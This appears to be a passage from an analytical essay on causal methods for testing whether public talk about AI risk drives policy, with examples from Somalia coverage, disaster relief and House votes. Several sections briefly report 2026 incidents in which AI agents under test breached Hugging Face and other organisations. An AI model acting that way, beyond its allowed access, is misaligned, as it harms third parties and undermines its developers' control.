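A researcher also can't solve the problem by combining a study finding that talk raises officials' attention to incidents with another finding that attention to incidents leads to laws. Imai and colleagues give a numerical example in which both steps have a positive average effect but the path as a whole has a negative one. In a version of their example about legislatures, talk leads officials in 30 percent of them to look into an incident, and they drop the bill because they find that existing law covers the case. In another 10 percent, talk distracts officials from an incident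 that would have led them to drop the bill. In the remaining 60 percent, looking into an incident would get the bill passed, but talk doesn't affect whether officials look.

On average, talk raises the chance that officials look by 30 − 10 = 20 points, and looking raises the chance of a law by 60 − 40 = 20 points. Yet the effect of talk through looking is −30 + 10 = −20 points, because talk changed whether officials looked only in legislatures where looking hurt the bill. A similar mismatch could occur with AI. Talk might mostly reach legislators with no power over the bill, while the laws depend on a few committee chairs who already knew about the incident.

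### Holding incidents fixed

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, suggest estimating something less ambitious, the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the cause if the mediator were set to the same level for everyone. In the example, the controlled direct effect of talk is 2 points if no legislature knows of an incident and 20 points if every legislature does. A nonzero value is enough to reject the claim that talk works only by drawing attention to incidents, but it doesn't show how much of the total effect comes from drawing attention to them. The two values have to be reported separately because neither represents the other.

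Adding recorded incidents to the regression would not estimate this reliably, for the same reason that adding lobbying failed when companies were responding to private vote counts. Acharya and colleagues describe a method with three stages. The researcher first estimates how much an incident adds to policy activity, using a regression that also includes talk, background differences and lobbying, which helps to measure the effect of incidents. She then subtracts that amount from the outcome wherever an incident occurred. Finally, she regresses what remains on talk and the background differences. She leaves lobbying out of this last regression so that the estimated effect of talk still includes the effect of the lobbying it provoked.

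One of their applications tests whether countries whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, which favoured men's labour, have fewer women in politics today. The estimated total effect on women's share of political positions is −2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be zero. With national income fixed at its average, the estimate is −4.8, with a standard error of 2.3. The estimates may differ because ploughs also made countries richer, which helped women into office and hid the rest of the effect.

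The method needs fewer assumptions than mediation analysis, but its assumptions would still be hard to defend for AI. The researcher has to measure everything that affects both what officials know about incidents and the policies they make, including what they heard in private. The basic version also assumes that the amount of lobbying doesn't change an incident's effect, although companies that lobby after an incident are often trying to change its effect.

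There are also too few cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 18-point interaction in the example, a researcher would need nearly 70 independent legislatures in each of the four situations, or about 270 in all. The United States has only 50 states, and they are not fully independent cases because a national incident reaches all of them at once.

A survey experiment could create the four situations directly by randomly giving people a warning about AI, an account of an incident, both or neither, then asking whether they support a bill. *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) describes designs that can help study mechanisms without relying on respondents' own, non-random beliefs about the mediator. The experiment would show whether the warning and the incident reinforce each other in stated opinions, but a legislature facing a real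 incident, lobbyists and a deadline could respond quite differently.

### When the developer issues the warning

New models raise all these problems and one more, because developers now publish their own judgements of how dangerous a model is. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. On 1 September it placed the model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it began the release. In each announcement OpenAI both reported a fact about the model and warned people about it, so each counts as a capability event and as AI risk talk.

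If a researcher codes the announcement only as a change in capability, they will attribute any effect of the warning to the model. Coding it only as talk makes the opposite error, and coding it as both produces two variables that rise on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. An outside measure of capability, such as independent test results for every leading model, would help. The researcher could then check whether officials respond more to a model whose developer has declared it dangerous than to one that scores as well but whose developer has not.

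Some declarations also come before anyone has established the capability. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cyberattacks as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Such a precaution increases talk without a measured jump in capability, and a study needs that kind of variation to separate the effect of talk from that of capability. But the variation is not random, because developers probably take precautions with the models that worry them most, and they may have told officials about those worries privately.

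### The summer and autumn of 2026

The order of events in 2026 can rule out some explanations without a regression. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Researchers have to choose which of these dates to use, because an official might have paid little attention to news of a hack at a technology company but been alarmed to hear that an AI developer's agents had done it.

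The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a state AI law, days before the attack, so the attack can't explain the signature or the legislature's earlier votes. It could still affect how officials enforce the law. Earlier incidents, earlier models, lobbying or talk could have produced the law, so ruling out the attack doesn't prove that talk was responsible. The timing does show that at least one state was prepared to act without an attack of this kind. A study that grouped events by month could easily miss the sequence and count SB 315 as a response to the attack.

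Dating incidents by when they happened can create the opposite mistake. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A list ordered this way would put the earliest of these incidents months before the Illinois signing, although the public didn't learn of them until after it.

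On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If Axios is right, the disclosure can't have started the investigation, even though the date of the official's confirmation suggests a reaction to the summer's events. The disclosure may still have widened the investigation.

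The attack itself is harder to rule out as a cause of the FTC's investigation. Hugging Face had made it public before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so the FTC could have opened its investigation in between. Axios's account also does not make clear whether the agency was responding to complaints, public warnings or its own findings. The date of the first internal authorisation or the first demand for documents would considerably narrow the possible causes.

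California's new AI laws came in September, after the attack. The state's legislators have to introduce most bills by February, and in 2026 they had until the end of August to pass them. The attack therefore can't have put a bill on the agenda if the bill was about AI from the start, but it could have affected amendments, votes in August or the governor's decision to sign. Legislators can also replace the whole text of an old bill late in the session, so a bill's number and date of introduction don't show whether it was always about AI. California publishes each amended version, so a researcher can compare the text as it stood on 16 July with the final law. A new clause on AI agents that escape their tests would be good evidence that the attack mattered. Identical text would rule out an effect on content but not on votes.

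One act in Congress has a much clearer link to the attack. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The inquiry would not have happened without the breach, but three years of earlier talk may have been necessary too. Hawley had been the senior Republican at the May 2023 hearing with Altman, and a senator who had never taken an interest in AI might have left the matter to others. If so, the incident and the earlier talk interacted to produce the inquiry.

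The order of events is little help in identifying what caused the policy steps taken from late September. The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents on 25 September, AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October. All three followed the July attack, the August reports on it, OpenAI's announcement about Astra, public essays by executives and a further incident at OpenAI on 20 September. Any of these earlier events could have contributed to any of the three steps.

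A count of the steps governments took after the attack may also include some they would have taken in any autumn. If governments take ten notable steps on AI in an average month, about ten will fall in the month after an incident even if the incident has no effect. A fair test would compare the number of steps in the weeks after the attack with the number in the weeks after many random dates, and in the same part of the legislative calendar in earlier years.

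These dates can't be used to test whether talk had prepared officials to respond, because the talk came before every act on the list. A researcher could compare whether legislators who had worked on AI before July 2026 introduced more bills about the attack than those who had not. The first group would probably introduce more. But they may have worked on AI because they already cared about it, in which case they would have responded to the attack even without any warning.

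## What if officials and executives produce the talk they later cite?

When Senator Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI, news coverage of it added to the AI risk talk that other officials could later cite as a reason to act. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this feedback can make the effect of talk on policy look much larger than it is. The size of the error depends on how much of the talk officials and executives start themselves.

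### Why the news follows official debate

Journalists may give officials this influence without meaning to. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that leading American news organisations "index" their coverage, limiting the views they report to the range that prominent officials express. Under this hypothesis, a critic outside government gets a respectful hearing mainly when some officials already share her view. If none do, she is most likely to make the news by protesting or breaking the law. Bennett meant the hypothesis to apply more to everyday policy coverage than to elections, and he expected the range of views to be wider on some issues than others.

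He thought journalists saw the habit as part of their professional duty. When he questioned Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, about the program's declining coverage of El Salvador, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress stopped talking about it.

Indexing could easily mislead a study of AI. Suppose three campaign groups issue the same warnings every month. In June two senators take up their cause and reporters start quoting the groups, and in September the senators' bill passes. A count of news articles would show a surge of warnings from campaigners followed by a law, even though the groups had said nothing new. The senators' interest caused both the coverage and the bill. The groups may have persuaded the senators, but the news count can't show whether they did.

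Bennett's theory is about government, but journalists may defer to AI chief executives in a similar way because companies hold much of the information about AI. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered it within a day, which is attention few academics could expect for their own essays.

### Who spoke first about Somalia

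The best-known test of whether news drives policy or follows it concerns the famine in Somalia in 1992. President George H. W. Bush announced an airlift of food in August and sent ground troops in December, and many commentators credited television pictures of starving children. The political scientist Jonathan Mermin compared the dates of stories on the three main US networks with events in Washington. Graybill (2004), in *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It*, sets out his findings on the three full stories that ran shortly before the airlift:

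| Network story | What officials had said or done |
|---|---|
| ABC, 22 July | A House committee held a hearing on Somalia that day, and Senator Nancy Kassebaum called for a UN security force |
| CBS, 31 July | The White House spokesman had called for urgent international attention on 27 July, and Senator Edward Kennedy had asked why the US wasn't acting |
| ABC, 13 August | Congress had spent ten days on speeches and resolutions about Somalia |

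The last story ran the day before Bush announced the airlift, so a study that dated the policy by its announcement might credit ABC. But Bush had already decided on the airlift in a meeting on 12 August. The networks had also run three full stories between January and early March, with no visible response from the White House.

The same pattern held for the decision to send troops. The three networks together gave Somalia 250 seconds between mid-September and 8 November. Four full stories followed a press conference by three senators on 9 November, and 95 reports followed Bush's decision of 26 November to send troops. Most of the coverage therefore came too late to influence the decision. Robinson (2001) also examined this decision, and he describes the idea of a media-driven intervention as an illusion in his title, *Operation Restore Hope and the Illusion of a News Media Driven Intervention*.

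Television may still have mattered earlier. CNN ran eight reports in two weeks in May, before the senators' summer campaign, and some of the senators may have seen them. Lawrence Eagleburger, then secretary of state, gave television much of the credit for Bush's decision, according to *The Western Media and Africa*. Bush had also read a private cable about the famine from the US ambassador to Kenya, on which he wrote that it was "very, very upsetting". Mermin's dates are good evidence that the three networks didn't put Somalia on Washington's agenda, but coverage may have strengthened the senators' case.

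Coverage wasn't sufficient for intervention either. The United States did not intervene to stop the killings in Rwanda in April and May 1994, though according to Graybill the networks covered them more heavily than they had covered Somalia in 1992, excluding coverage of the December landing there.

### What a vector autoregression tests

Researchers with data on many weeks or days often use a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of regressions that predict each group's behaviour from the recent behaviour of every group. Let C be the number of messages about AI from members of Congress in a week, and P the number from the public. With one week of history, the model is

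C this week = a + b × C last week + c × P last week + error

P this week = d + e × P last week + f × C last week + error.

The researcher chooses the length of a period and how many past periods, or lags, to include. She estimates both equations, then tests whether c is zero. If it isn't, last week's public messages help to predict this week's congressional messages, even after accounting for last week's congressional messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, although it is a claim about prediction. She tests f in the same way to see whether congressional messages help to predict public ones. She can then put a sudden rise in P into the equations and follow its consequences week by week, which economists call an impulse response.

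Including Congress's own past removes some of the error that comes from persistence. It doesn't remove a cause that reaches the two groups at different speeds. Suppose AI events, E, are unrelated from one week to the next. The public reacts at once, while Congress reacts a week later and half as strongly, because press officers have to approve a senator's statement. Neither group pays any attention to the other:

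P = E + other public talk

C = 0.5 × E last week + other congressional talk.

If events and other public talk each have a variance of 1, the VAR gives c = 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 and f = 0. The public appears to lead Congress, but not the reverse, even though neither affects the other.

Advance notice of a hearing can produce the same result, if campaigners post about it before the members do.

### Who leads whom in Congress

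In *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues applied this method to 651,116 tweets by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014. They compared these with tweets from 36 large media outlets and four samples of Twitter users: about 25,000 chosen at random, 10,000 who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. Software sorted the words into 100 topics, and the researchers kept the 46 that were political issues, such as gun violence and the minimum wage, none of which was AI.

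They calculated Y, the share of each group's attention that went to each issue each day, and converted it to log odds, log(Y ÷ (1 − Y)), because most shares were close to zero. Their model predicts each group's attention from every group's attention on each of the previous seven days, with a separate constant for each issue. The table gives the predicted cumulative response over 15 days, in percentage points of attention, when a group's attention to an issue rises from 0 to 10 percent for one day.

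| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the member's own party | about 3 | about 3 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

In the other direction, an equal rise in attention among Republicans in Congress predicted a rise of only 1.25 points among Republican supporters. Barberá and colleagues conclude that members are more likely to follow the public, especially their own supporters, than to lead it.

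This comparison uses equal shifts in attention, but members of Congress make large shifts more often than the public does. If their typical shift were three times as large as their supporters', scaling the Republican figures in proportion would show members moving supporters slightly more than the reverse. Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say it can't rule out hidden confounders.

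Their results on the media don't fit indexing well. The outlets followed party supporters more closely than they followed members of Congress, and shifts in media attention predicted later shifts in congressional attention better than the reverse. But Barberá and colleagues measured which issues the outlets covered, while Bennett's claim is about whose views appear once an issue is in the news, so both could be right.

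### The public, Congress and AI

Schiff's study of AI tweets addresses the question more directly. His data run from January 2017 to December 2019, although the Congresses he studied sat until January 2021. They cover about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 5,773 *New York Times* articles and only 1,477 congressional tweets. Schiff searched each text for keywords from three frames: ethics, innovation (mostly economic) and competition with other countries. A text could fit more than one frame.

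He first ran regressions relating two groups' output in the same week, allowing for trends. The table shows how much one group's output differed from its weekly average when the other's was one standard deviation higher. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Supposed influence | All AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | 22.4%* | 13.1% | 20.2%* | 3.7% |
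| *New York Times* on Congress | 13.1%* | 13.6% | 18.0%* | 3.7% |
| Congress on public | 2.4%* | 2.8% | 1.7%* | 1.4% |
| Congress on *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 6.1% | 9.0%* | 1.2% |

The gap between 22.4 and 2.4 percent could arise simply because congressional tweets were few and varied more around their average than the public's did. Schiff reads it as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress, but a correlation within one week is the same in both directions, and the two estimates have almost identical p-values, 0.003 and 0.002.

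His VAR, which included all three groups and two weekly lags, is better evidence on timing. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention to AI, while Congress had no detectable influence on the public. Schiff suggests that confounders are less likely when influence looks so one-sided. But in the invented example above, a single outside event produced perfectly one-sided results. He acknowledges that his models leave out focusing events and can support only limited causal claims.

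The VAR showed the same pattern across the frames as the simpler regressions, but that doesn't establish that the public had less influence on ethics than on innovation. The p-values in the first set of regressions imply that the 7-point gap between innovation and ethics has a standard error of about 12 points, if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

The hashtag users probably weren't the reason Congress took up AI ethics. The ethics frame went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Experts, journalists or the members themselves are more likely sources.

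The two studies also measure different publics. People who tweet with #AI have chosen to talk about AI, so they resemble Barberá's attentive users more than his random sample. Some may work for AI companies, so Schiff's "public" does not reliably measure talk from outside the industry.

### A government commissions a report

Officials can also produce talk about AI risk by paying for it. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and another in February 2026.

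Governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 welcomed the interim version, and experts commissioned by California drew on the full report in 2025. A researcher who began the timeline in January 2025, when the full report came out, would see an expert warning followed by official citations and miss that governments had commissioned the report in November 2023. This matters for a study of agenda-setting because a government that pays for a report on AI risk already has the subject on its agenda.

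The report could still have changed what governments did. They chose its subject and roughly when it would appear, but Bengio and his writers were responsible for its findings. An official who cites one of those findings may have changed her mind because of it, or she may want support for a decision she had already made. Drafts of a bill from before and after the report's publication could show which. If a threshold or a test appears in the bill only after the report proposed it, the report may have affected the content. If the text is the same and only a citation is new, the report probably served as justification. Officials citing findings that made their existing plans look inadequate would also suggest that the report influenced them.

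While Bengio's team was writing the full report, he also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Any resemblance between the two texts could come from the same people bringing the same ideas to both.

A government doesn't have to act on a report it commissions, either. In February 2025, about two weeks after the report's first full version appeared, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. If officials wanted the report only to justify a plan for broader safety work, they made little use of it.

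### From an essay to an accord: September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). Six days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord. Its safeguards include independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact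 Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

It is easy to argue that the essay influenced the accord. The essay came first, attracted a lot of attention and proposed one of the accord's main safeguards. President Trump had also seemed opposed, having said by 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026).

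But the White House may have changed its position very little. On 20 September Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, warned against putting "a throttle on our innovators" while supporting narrow guardrails agreed with China, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. A non-binding accord is consistent with that view. A researcher would have to establish how far the policy moved before asking what changed it.

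The essay and the accord also shared participants. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators on or soon after 12 September, then signed the accord, which contained a similar promise. For those two companies, the accord may only have recorded a decision already made. It could have had more effect on the other signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, if they had made no such commitment. Anyone studying the accord's content should therefore find out who proposed the evaluators and which companies had to be persuaded.

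The September essay's publication date is an unreliable starting point for tracing its effect on the accord. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse to defend his forest. Companies could have been discussing an accord with the White House throughout the summer. If so, Amodei may have written the September essay knowing what was under negotiation, and the accord would partly explain the essay.

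The Security Council briefing raises a similar problem, because the council decides whom to invite and so created the occasion for talk itself. A count of news articles published between 12 and 29 September would include coverage of the essay, the endorsements, the briefing and officials' replies, as if each were a separate outside pressure on the White House.

### Strategic and sincere warnings

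Many people suspect that executives warn about AI because it is good for business. Regulation can favour large companies. A required safety test that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. Warning the public that a product could be dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and an executive who helps to write mild rules may prevent stricter ones.

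In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation towards their own interests. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for the industry to gain influence. The experts worried mainly about weak, missing or lopsided regulation. Their opinions about how capture could happen don't establish that any particular warning was part of it. More direct evidence comes from *Time*, which reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

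There is also good reason to think the warnings are sincere. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before he helped to found Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton give similar warnings and have no AI laboratory's products to sell. In his January essay, Amodei criticised AI "doomerism" for exaggerated language but wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE. He was arguing against a shift in fashion towards AI's opportunities. Someone who believes that powerful AI is coming regardless might also found a company so that careful people lead its development, in which case the commercial interest would result from the belief.

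The wording of a warning can't settle whether it is self-interested, since readers of the same text can disagree. Quartz thought Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement", while saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, considered the charge that he was protecting his market position and rejected it.

A company's conduct is better evidence of its motives than its public warnings are. Researchers could compare what it says publicly about a bill with what its lobbyists ask for in private, and look at which rules it supports. A company that backs a rule exempting small developers is probably not trying to shut out startups, since the rule does little to burden them. Warnings that cluster around product launches would fit the publicity motive, but new products also give sincere people new reasons to worry. Acting against its commercial interests is some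 evidence that a company is sincere, though it may accept short-term losses to build a reputation for caution. Most executives probably have mixed motives, and the evidence may never show how much each motive matters.

Estimating whether a warning changed policy doesn't require knowing whether the speaker was sincere. Sincere and cynical warnings can both change a law or have no effect. The estimate does depend on whether the speaker was also influencing officials privately. Sincere executives lobby too, so even if Amodei meant every word, lobbying could still be the real cause.

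### Separating outside talk from inside talk

One remedy is to count AI risk talk without statements by officials and executives or coverage of them. Suppose newspapers publish 40 articles on AI risk in January, of which 10 report on officials, 10 report on executives and 20 originate elsewhere. In June they publish 100, of which 45 report on officials, 25 report on executives and 30 quote campaigners or academics. Ten of those 30 quote people reacting to a Senate hearing, so they are excluded too. The total number of articles has risen by 150 percent, but the number that originated outside government and the companies is still 20.

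Excluding articles by who is quoted would have missed those ten reactions, so researchers also need to record what prompted each article. Indexing makes even the remaining 20 suspect, because editors may have printed them only once officials were debating the subject. Open letters, academic papers and campaign groups' press releases are better sources because they don't depend on an editor's interest, although campaigners time their releases to coincide with hearings and company employees sign open letters.

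Leaving officials and executives out of the measure of talk also narrows the question a study can answer. Altman's testimony in May 2023 may have influenced senators more than any outsider did, and a study that excludes it can't measure that influence. Researchers should therefore estimate the effects of outsiders' and executives' talk separately. But if campaigners persuade a senator, her speech is a mediator, a step between their talk and the law, and leaving it out of the measure doesn't remove the campaigners' effect on the law.

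Tracing a phrase to its first use can show where an idea came from. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. In July, researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Frontier AI Regulation*, and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the government had renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name suggests officials were adopting the companies' vocabulary, but they had announced the taskforce before the paper came out.

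Phrase tracing can also weaken a claim of influence. The pause letter of March 2023 called for safety protocols audited by independent outside experts, more than three years before Amodei's September essay. The resemblance between the essay and the accord therefore doesn't show that the White House got the idea from Amodei. A more specific match, such as the same unusual definition of an evaluator's access, would be stronger evidence. Researchers should search for such matches in private memos as well as published texts, because a phrase may have circulated privately before anyone published it.

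The most valuable evidence is often the date of a private draft. Bush made his decision on Somalia on 12 August, so ABC's story of 13 August could not have caused it. For an AI law, researchers could look for officials' calendars, the first request to a legislature's drafting office and early versions sent to companies. If a clause first appears in a draft written after a warning, researchers still have to check who else contacted the drafters between the warning and the draft.

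Such records can be hard to get. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, and the public generally can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office. White House drafts of the September accord may therefore stay unavailable to the public until at least 2034. The companies that signed it presumably have copies, which a court or a congressional committee could demand sooner.

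## Can unrelated news isolate the effect of attention to AI?

Researchers who can't see private drafts can look for changes in AI coverage that neither officials nor executives caused. Unrelated news causes such changes by taking up reporters' time and space in the newspaper. Suppose two equally serious AI incidents become public a month apart, one in a slow news week and the other in the week a famous actor dies. Newspapers cover the first and ignore the second. If, over many such pairs, officials respond more often to the incidents from slow weeks, then coverage probably made the difference, because the unrelated news didn't affect how serious the incidents were.

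Economists call the competing news an instrument, meaning something that changes the amount of AI coverage and affects policy in no other way. The second condition, called the exclusion restriction, is an assumption. It would fail if, for example, the actor's funeral kept many senators from their work that week.

### A storm in India and a shooting near Atlanta

Eisensee and Strömberg used this method to study US aid after foreign disasters. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid. He made no declaration for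 the 1999 storm.

Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The networks covered roughly 10 percent of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent. Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news by whether a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games and by news pressure, the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its first three stories. News pressure averaged just under 8 minutes, but reached 16.5 on the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murder. The researchers averaged news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster and allowed for differences between countries, types of disaster, years and months.

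| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief | Implied effect of coverage on relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes for the top three stories | −4 points | −3 points | 74 points |
| Olympic Games | −5 points | −6 points | 110 points |

The 2.4 minutes are two standard deviations of news pressure. The last column comes from dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage. With the rounded figures in the first row, this is

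3 ÷ 4 = 0.75,

or 75 points, and the unrounded figures give 74. The 110 points in the second row can't be right, since no probability can rise by more than 100 points, but it shows how imprecise these estimates are. Using both kinds of competing news, and controlling for the numbers killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 points, with a standard error of 25. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 points to the maximum of 100.

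### Why the estimate applies to only a few disasters

The 68-point effect applies only to disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, so it doesn't mean that news coverage decides two-thirds of US disaster relief. Suppose 100 disasters each happened once in a quiet month and once in a busy one. The busy month would keep 4 of them out of the news, and 3 of those 4 would lose their relief as a result. The other 96 would get the same coverage in both months, because they are either so large that the networks always report them or so small that they never do. The comparison therefore can't show whether coverage affects relief for those 96.

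Coverage probably matters much less for other disasters. The earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to attract US relief with or without television coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg also ran ordinary regressions, in which disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. Controlling for the numbers killed and affected reduced the gap to between 13 and 16 points. Those counts don't fully measure severity, such as how desperate the survivors were, so the remaining gap probably still overstates the effect of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed about 16 points.

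The figures of 16 and 68 are compatible because they describe different disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg predicted each disaster's chance of making the news from its type, place, date and severity. Coverage was associated with 23 more points of relief among disasters with an even chance of making the news, and with almost none among those that were nearly certain to be covered or ignored. Applying the 68 points to all disasters would overstate the influence of television at least fourfold.

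### Were the officials distracted too?

Big news could also reduce relief by distracting the officials who grant it. To check for this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had raised political issues, and the effect of the Olympics on relief stayed the same. They also dropped the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year. An ambassador might neglect a flood after a terrorist attack on New York, but he is unlikely to declare a disaster just because there is little other news. The estimate from the remaining, quieter periods was 85 points, with a standard error of 46, so this check is encouraging but weak.

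Even a little distraction would noticeably bias the estimate. Suppose busy news directly lowered the chance of relief by 1 point because officials were occupied. Lost coverage would then account for only 2 of the 3 lost points, so the true effect would be 2 ÷ 4, or 50 points, instead of 75. Dividing by 0.04 multiplies any such error by 25, so the exclusion restriction must hold almost exactly when an instrument barely changes coverage.

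The relief decision suited this method unusually well because one official could make it within days, it had a date, and the first sum was small (at most $25,000 until 2002). But Eisensee and Strömberg can't say why coverage made relief more likely. Viewers may have pressed their representatives to act, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken the broadcast as a sign that Americans cared.

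### Votes on distracting days

Distracting news may also affect how legislators vote. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, examined 666 votes in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. They estimated each district's position on a bill by checking whether the industries and causes linked to residents who gave to political campaigns supported or opposed it. They also added up the money each member received from interest groups that took the opposite position to the district's.

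On an ordinary day, an additional $11,000 of this money was associated with an 8.3-point higher chance that the member voted against the district. Around the peak of coverage of a deadly American disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting, the same amount was associated with a 20.8-point higher chance. For example, the House voted to repeal a tax on medical devices on 18 June 2015, the day after a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Balles and colleagues left out bills related to the event, such as an immigration bill after a terrorist attack.

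The 8.3 points could arise without influence from donors, because groups give to members who already agree with them. The extra 12.5 points are harder to explain that way, because the timing of the shooting was unrelated to donations. The result also fits the idea that members take advantage of inattention. Distraction made no clear difference to members' voting in general, or to the link between their votes and money from groups that agreed with the district. But the data include only 63 votes from the most distracting days. Although the study covers more than 217,000 individual decisions, hundreds of members voting on the same afternoon share the same news.

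*Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) found much the same thing in 1,525 House bills. It used only natural disasters, because a mass shooting might change what gun groups want from Congress. When a disaster struck, the evening news cut its political coverage by about 0.6 minutes, from an average of about 9, for about three days. On the day of the disaster and the day after, the correlation between donations and votes was more than twice its usual size, even among members from unaffected states.

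These two studies use nearly the same sources, so the second is more a check on the first than a separate confirmation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that House leaders moved sensitive votes to the days after a disaster, but Balles and colleagues found some evidence that they did when control of the government was split between parties. Kaplan and colleagues treat the evening news as a stand-in for all the attention people pay to politics, including newspapers and conversation, so dividing the change in votes by 0.6 minutes of television would not give the effect of a minute of news.

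A study of AI votes could copy this design to test whether legislators vote differently on an AI bill when few people are watching. That is a narrower question than whether warnings led to a law. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because AI donors now fund both sides of the argument. A member who has taken money from a group that wants stricter rules might vote for a stricter bill than her district wants when few people are watching.

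### When officials choose the busy day

Eisensee and Strömberg could rely on the Olympics because earthquakes happen regardless of what else is in the news. But officials choose when to act, and some consider what else will be in the news before they decide.

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, found that Israeli attacks on Palestinians were more likely when important, predictable events were about to dominate the next day's US news. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and that Israel could easily postpone. They found no such timing in Palestinian attacks, which makes it less likely that US news coincided with more violence on both sides. The next day's news mattered because, according to the Paris School of Economics, stories that ran a day after an attack were much more likely to include funerals and interviews with victims'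 relatives. In a policy brief, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2017) quote an account of military planning: "we schedule helicopter operations for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily".

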